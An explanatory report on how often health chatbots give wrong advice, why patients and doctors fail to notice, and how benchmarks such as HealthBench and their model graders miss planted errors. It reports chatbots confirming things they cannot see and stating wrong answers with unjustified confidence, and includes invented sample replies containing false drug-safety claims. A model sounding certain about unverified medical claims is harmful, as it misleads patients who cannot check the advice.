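*Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) found a similar limit in wound care at home. Seven models made errors in 68% of replies when they had only the conversation and its immediate setting. Adding the written procedure cut this to 63%, and adding the patient's aftercare leaflet cut it to 55%. But the procedure also led to new mistakes, because it listed the next step but did not show whether the patient had finished the current one. Models also sometimes confirmed things they could not see, with replies such as "Yes, that is tape". In those cases, asking the patient a question would have been more useful than adding another document.

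## Why readers do not notice the errors

Most of these errors would do less harm if readers could spot them. Few patients can check a dose or a diagnosis directly, so they rely on cues such as how well the answer is written, how confident and detailed it sounds, and whether it cites sources. These cues work fairly well when a person wrote the answer, because someone who writes a clear, specific reply about ramipril has usually had to learn something about the drug first. A language model can produce the same kind of text whether the medical content is right or wrong.

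A cue helps only if it appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones. In terms of odds,

odds that an answer is right, given the cue = odds beforehand × P(cue | right) ÷ P(cue | wrong)

Good writing is poor evidence that a chatbot's answer is right if the chatbot writes almost as well when it is wrong. Suppose 80% of answers are right. If people write well in 90% of their right answers and 45% of their wrong ones, a well-written answer has an 89% chance of being right. If a chatbot writes well in 99% of its right answers and 98% of its wrong ones, that chance stays at about 80%. Details can also mislead readers, as in the invented rule that ibuprofen is safe with ramipril for up to ten days.

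*Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023) found that more than half of people moved towards an AI's verdict on a health claim when told only that "the AI thinks" the claim is true or false. Readers also compare advice with what they already believe. PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI* reports on an experiment in which how intuitive the advice was mattered more than who gave it. A chatbot that accepts a user's own mistake may therefore seem especially believable to that user.

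### Ratings of accurate and inaccurate answers

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025) tested whether lay readers could tell good AI answers from bad ones. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged the accuracy of each AI answer, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. Each participant then read ten questions with answers, drawn at random from 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers.

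In the first experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, as expected by chance, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

In the second, 96 people rated the answers without knowing who wrote them. All the scores except validity are out of 5.

| Answer | Judged valid | Trustworthy | Complete and satisfactory | Would follow the advice |
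|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.03 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.77 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.55 | 3.68 |

Readers rated the less accurate AI answers slightly lower than the accurate ones, but trusted them about as much as the doctors' answers. The three kinds of answer didn't differ significantly in length, emotional tone or reading difficulty, so those features did little to help readers tell them apart.

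Some of the "inaccurate" answers may have been acceptable, so readers may have been less gullible than the results imply. An answer counted as low accuracy even if three physicians marked it "maybe" and the fourth marked it "yes". These physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy.

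The doctors' answers were also short forum replies, and some contained typos, which probably lowered their scores. GPT-3 is long obsolete. Newer models make fewer mistakes but also write better, so the remaining mistakes may be no easier to notice.

### Bean and colleagues' trial with 1,298 people

Ratings can't establish what people would do with an answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to use chatbots to decide what to do in medical scenarios. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain each one. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema.

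Participants imagined they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses.

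The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table compares how the models performed on their own with how often they mentioned a relevant condition when talking to participants.

| Model | Right course of action, alone | Relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition, in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
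| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The participants did far worse than the models alone. With any of the three chatbots, they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If chatbot users named a relevant condition in a third of cases, for example, the control group would have done so in about 47%.

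The success rate fell from about 95% with the full scenario to 69% in the conversation, and then to about half that in the participant's final answer. Missing facts explain much of the first drop. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later.

The second drop is more closely related to whether people notice errors. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they would have done almost as well by picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

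Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The second person could not see the first person's reply, so they had no sign that the advice was wrong. Another participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Some people did check what they were told. One withheld a symptom and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions, and others steered the conversation away from a mistake.

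The trial took place between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models may ask better questions, which could reduce the first loss. But the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of the full scenarios, so more medical knowledge alone could hardly have closed the gap. The participants also weren't ill. A person with a real headache might describe it better, or might be too frightened to think clearly.

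### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Medical training helps people spot errors, but not reliably. Clinicians can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, and it affected medicine long before chatbots. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases.

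For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers in Pakistan recruited 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations that half of the doctors received for three of the cases.

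Doctors who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. This difference is averaged over all six cases, so if it came entirely from the three with errors, scores on those three were about 28 points lower. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of doctors in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

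The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. The researchers also chose how many errors to insert, and a real chatbot might make fewer.

Experience gives partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms classified correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

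Those suggestions were simple categories, with no persuasive text. According to the review, a chatbot's fluent, assured language plausibly makes automation bias worse, but the review found no study that had tested this directly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more when a recommendation is harder to check. If so, patients should be more vulnerable than doctors, because they can check less of a medical answer.

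People can benefit from AI overall and still fail to notice when it misleads them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students made more accurate diagnoses on average after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, which suggests they noticed it had changed their minds but not whether the change was for the better.

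### When stated confidence does not match accuracy

A wrong answer would be easier to catch if the chatbot sounded less sure of it. Calibration is the match between how confident a system sounds or reports itself to be and how often it is right. To measure it, researchers can group answers by stated confidence and compare each group with its actual accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

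Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Suppose a chatbot gives 60 answers with a stated confidence of 95%, and 48 of them (80%) are right. It gives another 40 with a stated confidence of 70%, and 26 of those (65%) are right. The chatbot is overconfident in both groups, and its error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points.

A chatbot generates "definitely" or "95% sure" in the same way as the rest of its reply, so poor calibration is unsurprising. Leaflets and guidelines use assured language, and a model trained on them can use the same tone for a drug it has little information about. Tests that reward guessing give developers little reason to correct this, and people who rate replies may prefer the more assured one. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which chatbots' overconfident tone did not always match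 their accuracy. A related problem is that GPT-5.2 worded weak guideline recommendations too firmly.

Even perfect calibration may not help much. A chatbot that reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet the reader still can't tell which answers are wrong. Stated confidence is useful only if it varies with the risk of error. Software can also compute uncertainty from a model's probabilities or from repeated answers, but ordinary chatbot users rarely see the result.

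### Disclaimers and their effects

AI models now add medical disclaimers to far fewer answers. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common patient questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for those from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included none.

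The starting point comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the decline was uneven, with Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, still including a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. The researchers counted a disclaimer only if the answer stated that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice, so "ask your doctor" didn't count. They also used the models through a programming interface, which leaves out fixed warnings such as the "AI can make mistakes" line in the ChatGPT app.

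The old disclaimers were poorly targeted. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. But putting a disclaimer on every answer wouldn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether fuller warnings work better. They randomly assigned 500 US adults to see either the standard "AI can make mistakes" line or a series of cards that described particular risks with examples. Some cards dealt with health, and some participants were also told why the errors occur. Everyone then read the same five chatbot conversations about health.

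The cards lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, and the health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones. But the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. The confidence score was 3.97 with the standard line and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could easily be chance. People who understood AI better did become more confident in their decisions after seeing the cards.

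Lower trust could also lead people to doubt correct answers, so it isn't necessarily an improvement. The study measured attitudes and did not test whether participants could identify a wrong answer. Both groups saw some kind of warning, so the results can't show whether the standard line has any effect.

In *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over screenshots of chatbot answers about travel and about sleep and tiredness. Half of the participants also saw source labels and a short note recommending that they check the answer. The labels and note raised the intention to check from 4.41 to 4.72 out of 7 but made no clear difference to the intention to follow the advice.

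Only 27% of people without the additions opened an optional panel of source information, compared with 42% of people with them, and the difference could be due to chance. The source labels were generic, such as "authoritative source A", and didn't lead to real sources. Perceived trustworthiness was slightly lower with the labels, so such labels don't always make an answer more convincing.

Warnings about particular answers look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases using advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that again contained deliberate errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's benchmark score and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three other AI models, shown with a traffic light. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice. The approach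 depends on the other models detecting the error, and they may miss errors that come from training text all the models share.

### Comparison with web pages and human advice

People misjudge other health information too. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* describes online health information as fragmented, inconsistent and hard for laypeople to evaluate, and search results can overemphasize severe or unlikely conditions. Human advice also has problems, and the readers in Shekar's study couldn't tell whether the advice they read came from a doctor.

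Search can also make people more confident, sometimes with good reason. In *Relationship between diagnostic accuracy and self-confidence among medical students*, Google search raised the share of correct diagnoses from 63.6% to 76.2%, and average confidence rose from 4.9 to 5.9 out of 7. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students. Those with access to a language model identified the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without it. The two studies used different cases and students, so they don't show that a chatbot is better than Google.

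The control group in Bean's trial allows a more direct comparison for the general public. Across all four groups, people chose the right course of action only 43% of the time, and using a chatbot made no clear difference. It did make people worse at naming the possible causes. One possible reason is that a search shows several pages, which may disagree, and readers can often tell when a page belongs to a shop. A chatbot combines such sources into one answer, which is easier to read but removes some of the signs that would make a careful reader suspicious.

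## Scoring answers with test questions and rubrics

Because readers miss many errors, developers and researchers use standard tests to find them. In the simplest tests, every question has one right answer. Questions from the public rarely have just one, so in newer tests a grader compares each reply with a list of criteria.

### Medical exam questions

A medical exam question usually describes a patient and offers several answers, only one of which is correct. Marking is quick and takes no medical judgement. A wrong choice suggests the model lacked a fact or reasoned badly.

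Even this marking can go wrong. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) ran 61 models on 30 medical tests. In early trials, some models chose the correct option but lost the mark because they wrote it in an unexpected format. The order of the options also affected some models, especially small ones.

High exam scores are weak evidence of how well a model answers patients. Exam questions come with a list of options, which patients don't supply, and seeing "acetaminophen" on the list may be enough to prompt the right choice. The examiner has also picked out the relevant facts, so the model never needs to ask for any. Only the chosen letter is graded, so an invented dose in the explanation doesn't lower the score. In Afrasyab's study, models that did well on exam questions sometimes picked a medical answer even when the patient's case was missing.

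Exams also leave out much of what people ask about. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) cites research in which questions about suicide and self-harm made up less than 0.7% of benchmark collections.

Warner and colleagues found that one popular older collection of exam-style tests was mostly saturated, meaning the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first on the tests with checkable answers but eighth of 12 models on the open-ended ones. Other models graded the open-ended answers, so part of the difference in rank could reflect the graders' preferences.

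The study also found that recent medical models usually did better than their general counterparts. But specialised models have done badly on planted falsehoods and in less common languages, so extra medical training can apparently raise test scores without fixing those weaknesses.

### Med-HALT and MedHallu

Med-HALT, which Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu introduced in 2023, adapts exam questions to test for hallucination. In one part, "none of the above" replaces the correct option. For example, the question might be "Which of these drugs is an ACE inhibitor?", with the options amlodipine, bisoprolol, losartan and none of the above. All three drugs lower blood pressure, but none is an ACE inhibitor, so a model that picks losartan has given a plausible but wrong answer. Other parts include nonsensical questions and wrong answers presented as correct.

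Such items can detect a model that won't reject false options. They can't measure how often it invents facts in its own words.

MedHallu (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can recognise a hallucination. Each item pairs a correct answer from a research abstract with a similar but false answer written by a language model. One question is whether mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, help reshape the lace plant's leaves as some of its cells die. In the correct answer, the findings implicate mitochondria early in the process. In the false answer, mitochondria act through calcium channels and certain enzymes, which sounds at least as scientific.

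This item is about botany, and the words "our findings" reveal which answer is correct. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *When Rubrics Fail* that 510 of 1,000 correct answers in MedHallu made sense only alongside the study they came from. The false answers seldom depended on a study in this way, so a model could identify many of them without knowing any medicine.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

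HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, scores free-text answers. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and the model being tested replies to the last message in each. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 scoring criteria for OpenAI. Some criteria apply to many conversations, and the average conversation has about 11.

Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A model grader, GPT-4.1, decides separately whether the reply meets each one. The score is

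score = Σ mᵢwᵢ ÷ Σ max(wᵢ, 0)

where wᵢ is the number of points for criterion i, and mᵢ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not. The bottom of the fraction counts only positive points. "Meeting" a negative criterion means making the mistake it describes.

Here is an invented rubric for the question about taking ibuprofen with ramipril:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
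| Warns that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys or weaken ramipril's effect | +8 | Met | Not met |
| Asks about kidney disease and other medicines | +6 | Not met | Not met |
| Advises checking with a doctor or pharmacist first | +4 | Met | Not met |
| Uses plain language | +2 | Met | Met |
| States that the combination is safe for everyone | −9 | Not met | Met |

Reply A earns 14 of the 20 available points, or 70%. Reply B earns 2 and loses 9, so it scores −7 out of 20, or −35%. HealthBench averages these scores over all conversations.

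Reply A lost points only for not asking a question, which an exam could not have detected. Rubrics can also cover warnings, tone and whether the model tells someone to go to hospital. Nigam Shah, who works on another medical benchmark, MedHELM, described physician-written criteria as "a very good way to do such evaluations" in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

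But a rubric can cover only what its writer thought of. Suppose Reply A also tells the person to take 20,000 mg of ibuprofen instead of 200 mg. None of the five criteria covers dosage, so the reply still scores 70%.

### HealthBench Professional and the length adjustment

HealthBench Professional, from 2026, tests how well AI helps clinicians. It has 525 tasks from 190 physicians in more than 50 countries. The tasks cover advice on patient care, writing and documentation, and finding research. They average only about two criteria each, and OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to grade the answers.

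A longer reply has more chances to meet positive criteria, even if much of it is unnecessary. OpenAI therefore also reports scores adjusted for length:

adjusted score = original score − k × (length − 2,000) ÷ 500

Length is the average number of characters in a reply. The value of k is 1.47 for HealthBench Professional and 2.99 for HealthBench. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) explains that the company derived these values by running several of its models at different levels of verbosity. Replies shorter than 2,000 characters gain points.

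GPT-6 Astra averaged 3,185 characters on HealthBench Professional, so it loses 1.47 × 1,185 ÷ 500, or about 3.5 points, and its score falls from 68.2 to 64.7. The adjustment discourages padding, but it deducts as many points for a necessary warning as for a pointless sentence of the same length. It may also fit other companies' models less well.

### Current scores

The table combines OpenAI's August figures with those in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on 22 September because it had misconfigured the earlier tests. The table gives adjusted scores out of 100, with original scores in brackets.

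| Model | HealthBench Professional | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 38.4 (40.7) | 51.4 (50.9) | 22.9 (21.3) | 94.7 (94.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version for ChatGPT | 54.0 (56.6) | 55.0 (52.1) | 31.4 (27.1) | 95.5 (95.3) |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 (57.2) | 56.5 (58.4) | 31.5 (33.8) | 95.6 (95.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, as listed with Astra | 60.5 (64.1) | 57.0 (55.6) | 33.1 (31.1) | 95.5 (95.3) |
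| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 (68.2) | 58.3 (56.9) | 36.6 (34.2) | 95.5 (95.4) |

HealthBench Hard contains especially difficult conversations. HealthBench Consensus uses only 34 general criteria, each applied where most of the physicians consulted agreed it was relevant. GPT-6 Astra's score therefore ranges from 36.6 to 95.5, depending on the version of the test. These scores are not percentages of correct answers.

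The length adjustment can also change the ranking. GPT-5.5 scores higher than Astra on HealthBench before the adjustment and lower after it. The two entries for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by 6.5 points on HealthBench Professional. They are probably different versions of the model, perhaps with different amounts of reasoning. The lower score is for the version OpenAI put into ordinary ChatGPT in August.

Scores from different teams are even harder to compare. The Baichuan team gave the older GPT-5.2-High 63.3 on HealthBench, which is higher than either of OpenAI's figures for Astra. The two teams ran the test separately, and the models may have written replies of very different lengths, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI's health answers have got worse. Warner and colleagues also replaced GPT-4.1 with the cheaper GPT-5 mini as the grader.

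Comparing a model's score with doctors' scores can help put it in context. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a Chinese test based on real online consultations, physicians who had time to deliberate scored higher than the best model on a subset of cases.

OpenAI believes HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, where the remaining differences in their scores may reflect the test more than the models. The company recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring further progress because gains there have better predicted gains on its other internal tests.

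### Errors that leave the score unchanged

Farrow and colleagues tested whether a rubric score falls when someone adds a serious error to an answer. In their opening example, one answer gives a safe instruction and the other contains a hundredfold dose error. The same grader, using the same rubric, gave them indistinguishable scores.

The researchers measured how well rubrics separate pairs of answers with the paired AUROC:

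AUROC = (1/N) × Σ [1 if S(a⁺) > S(a⁻); ½ if they are equal; 0 otherwise]

Here N is the number of pairs, S(a⁺) is the score of the better answer in a pair, and S(a⁻) is the score of the one with the error. The result is the share of pairs in which the better answer scores higher, plus half the share of ties. It is 1 if the better answer always scores higher, and 0.5 if every pair ties or the grader picks at random.

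#### What makes a rubric sensitive to errors

They began with 490 MedHallu pairs, leaving out items whose correct answers depended on the original study. Three graders scored each pair with three kinds of rubric. The most general had 12 fixed criteria, such as medical accuracy and relevance, and the most detailed had about 29 written for each question.

With the general rubric, the small model Qwen3-14B got an AUROC of 0.397 on the hard pairs, so it favoured the false answer more often than the true one. GPT-4.1, a stronger grader, got 0.641. With the detailed rubric, which spells out the facts so that a grader needs less medical knowledge, the two did almost equally well, at 0.736 and 0.792.

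About 79% of the detailed criteria concerned specific facts that someone could look up. When the researchers removed these, GPT-4.1's AUROC on the hard pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662. Ties rose from 3.6% to 39% because the remaining criteria, such as clarity and completeness, often applied equally to both answers.

The software that wrote the detailed rubrics had an unusual advantage: it could read most of the abstract behind each correct answer. Farrow and colleagues found that a simple program that checked whether an answer agreed with that text did nearly as well as the rubrics. Rubrics will probably do worse on ordinary health questions.

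#### Planting one error at a time

For the main experiment, OpenAI's o3 answered 500 HealthBench conversations. Two other models judged which of 13 types of error could plausibly fit into each answer. Another model then inserted errors only where both agreed, changing the rest of the answer as little as possible. For a dosage error, for example, it could replace no more than six tokens.

A program checked the size of each edit. Another model checked that the error was present, could affect diagnosis or treatment, and read naturally. The team did the same with HealthBench Professional and *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test that collects real cases from online medical discussions. The table shows which answer in each pair got the higher score.

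| Test | Pairs | Original higher | Same score | Faulty answer higher | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, then judged whether the errors mattered in 117 HealthBench pairs. Two reviewers assessed each pair. In 80.3% of the 234 reviews, the reviewer thought the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs.

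In one case, the original answer suggested acetaminophen or ibuprofen for a child's ear infection, and the altered answer suggested aspirin. Both reviewers objected, since aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome in children, a rare but dangerous condition. Two other reviewers disagreed about an invented study used to support a correct statistic on hair transplants. One thought the patient already had enough accurate information, while the other thought the study might persuade someone to have the operation.

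#### Which errors the rubrics missed

The next table lists the 13 error types. The third column shows how often the original answer scored higher on HealthBench. The last column shows how often the grader caught the error when the researchers added a criterion describing that type.

| Planted error | Reviews that judged it could change care | Original scored higher | Caught by added criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
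| Under-triage: advises waiting when the person needs care | 100% | 73% | 44% |
| Treatment error: recommends something that contradicts the evidence | 94% | 61% | 62% |
| Missed contraindication: recommends a treatment unsafe for this patient | 94% | 57% | 57% |
| Over-triage: urges immediate care for a minor problem | 72% | 47% | 86% |
| Omission: leaves out a critical step or safeguard | 94% | 34% | 2% |
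| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 31% | 27% |
| Overgeneralisation: applies a finding too widely | 67% | 20% | 1% |
| Dosage error: gives the wrong amount, frequency or timing | 100% | 20% | 31% |
| Additional diagnosis: adds one without enough evidence | 72% | 19% | 60% |
| Evidence fabrication: invents a study, statistic or guideline | 50% | 19% | 91% |
| Overconfidence: expresses unjustified certainty | 67% | 18% | 15% |
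| Threshold error: gives the wrong cut-off or target | 100% | 16% | 17% |
| Failure to seek information | 56% | Only 6 pairs | Only 6 pairs |

The reviewers all agreed that the wrong doses and thresholds could change care, but the original answer scored higher in at most a fifth of those pairs. Each type had only 18 reviews, so small differences in the second column don't mean much.

A physician writing a rubric can anticipate that someone with chest pain should go to hospital, but will find it much harder to anticipate every number a model might get wrong. After setting aside the general criteria, Farrow and colleagues found that no criterion addressed the altered content in 88% of threshold errors, 72% of dosage errors and 24% of under-triage errors.

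They conclude that missing criteria are the main problem. But even relevant criteria were poor at detecting many errors, with an AUROC of just 0.609 when the researchers looked at each criterion separately. For example, a criterion that only requires the answer to name a drug won't detect a wrong dose.

Adding criteria helps only if they address the error. Conversations with longer rubrics had fewer ties, but the AUROC hardly improved, because the extra criteria sometimes favoured the faulty answer.

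HealthBench Professional's result is unsurprising because the benchmark has so few criteria per task. It may still rank models well, as OpenAI reports, because ranking depends on average performance over many tasks. But a high score is weak evidence that any particular answer contains no dangerous error.

#### How far the targeted criteria helped

The added criteria were worth −7 points each and closely followed the descriptions of the error types. They caught most cases of fabricated evidence and over-triage but hardly any omissions or overgeneralisations. A criterion about failure to seek information was useless because the grader applied it to about 45% of the unaltered answers.

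The 91% detection rate for fabricated evidence is also misleading. Farrow and colleagues replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, and the grader still flagged 29 of them as fabricated, sometimes on the grounds that 2026 was in the future. It also flagged 8 of 10 real studies from before 2024. The grader seems to have treated almost any study in these passages as invented, so a developer who used this criterion might penalise models for citing current research.

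Checking claims against search results caught many of the errors that rubrics missed, but also flagged many of the original answers.

#### How far the result carries over

The errors were artificial, so these percentages don't measure how often rubrics miss the mistakes that chatbots make on their own. Nobody had confirmed that the original answers were error-free, either. In some pairs, the faulty answer probably won because of random variation in the grading. When GPT-4.1 regraded the same HealthBench pairs on another day, 86.9% of the outcomes stayed the same.

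The result does not depend entirely on one grader. On a similar set of HealthBench pairs, the original answer scored higher in 30.8% of pairs with GPT-4.1, 39.8% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 40.9% with GLM 5.2. Ties were the most common outcome with all three. However, GLM 5.2 gave the faulty answer the higher score in 17.2% of pairs, almost twice as often as GPT-4.1.

### How far model graders can be trusted

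Researchers usually test a model grader by comparing its decisions with physicians' decisions. Simple agreement rates can mislead because replies meet most of the criteria. If physicians mark 80% of criteria as met, a grader that always answers "met" will agree with them 80% of the time.

Researchers therefore often use macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The grader that always answers "met" gets 0.89 on the first and 0 on the second, so its macro-F1 is about 0.44. *EvidenceAgentBench* reports that GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians on HealthBench. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 matched or exceeded the average agreement among physicians on five of the seven HealthBench themes.

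Matching a typical physician is a modest standard for a model grader, because physicians often disagree. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians' scores for the same reply differed by 0.235 on average, where the maximum score is 1. A grader that meets this standard can still give a very different score from another physician.

Human grading has its own problems. Yang and Ko, in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies in which people judged health answers. Most panels had five or fewer members, usually from a single specialty, and many researchers made up their own rubrics. A large test graded consistently by a model may well be more informative than a small one graded by three doctors.

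#### Strict and lenient graders

*MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five graders on 6,853 decisions that physicians had made. The larger open models were too lenient, marking as met many of the criteria that physicians had marked as not met. GPT-5 was too strict, marking criteria as met nearly 19 percentage points less often than the physicians did. The grader the team chose differed from the physicians by 3.8 points.

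A researcher can't correct for this by adding a fixed number of points, because the difference between graders depends on the mix of criteria. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the open model Gemma 4 31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for particular conversations, but stricter on the 34 general ones. The team compared models only when the same grader had scored them, which seems the safest approach.

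Farrow and colleagues found that graders also disagree more about general criteria than about criteria written for particular questions. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 87.6% of decisions about the question-specific criteria, but only 70.7% about the general ones. Graders can more easily judge whether an answer names a particular drug than whether it is appropriate overall.

Graders agree much more closely on some tests. In *MedRealMM*, three graders scored answers to 200 cases, though all the answers came from one model. The graders' average scores differed by less than 3%. Their agreement on individual criteria, corrected for chance, was above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

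#### Grading with and without a rubric

Rubrics make model graders more useful. In *LiveMedBench*, scores from a rubric-based grader had a correlation of 0.54 with physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for a model without a rubric. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa asked five models to score the harm in medical answers from 0 to 1, with a written description of each kind of harm but no list of facts to check. Gemma 3 27B's scores for social harm, such as stereotyping, averaged 2.08 times the panel's mean. The researchers used the median of the five scores for each answer so that one strict or lenient grader could not decide the result, but a median can't correct a mistake that most of the graders share.

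Graders can agree more with one another without grading better. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying the wording of rubrics made model graders agree more with one another but no more with people.

Model graders can also favour their own output and longer answers. OpenAI develops the models in its system cards and supplies the HealthBench graders, so the graders may favour its models. Because the conversations and rubrics are public, other researchers can grade the same replies with another company's model and see whether the ranking changes.

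## Checking answers claim by claim and estimating uncertainty

Rubrics miss many errors because their writers can't anticipate everything a model might get wrong. Claim-level checking starts from the answer instead. A program splits the answer into atomic claims, looks for evidence on each one, labels the claim and combines the labels into a score. Other methods need no such evidence and look for signs that the model is uncertain.

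### Splitting, searching and labelling

Suppose a chatbot gives the person who takes ramipril the five-sentence reply in the first column below. The reply is invented for illustration.

| Sentence | Atomic claims and labels |
|---|---|
| Ramipril is an ACE inhibitor, which relaxes the blood vessels. | Ramipril is an ACE inhibitor: supported. ACE inhibitors relax the blood vessels: supported. |
| Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and keep ramipril from working properly. | Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure: supported. Ibuprofen can keep ramipril from working properly: supported. |
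| If you also take a water pill, adding ibuprofen can damage your kidneys. | Taking ibuprofen with ramipril and a water pill can damage the kidneys: supported. |
| Otherwise, you can safely take ibuprofen for up to ten days. | People on ramipril who take no water pill can safely take ibuprofen for up to ten days: refuted. |
| Acetaminophen has no effect on blood pressure, and turmeric capsules are safe with ramipril. | Acetaminophen has no effect on blood pressure: refuted. Turmeric capsules are safe with ramipril: uncertain. |

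The Canadian advice against NSAIDs for people with high blood pressure counts against the ten-day rule, and the 2022 trial of acetaminophen contradicts the claim that it has no effect. The claim about turmeric is uncertain because, as the NHS notes, there is very little information about taking herbal remedies with ramipril.

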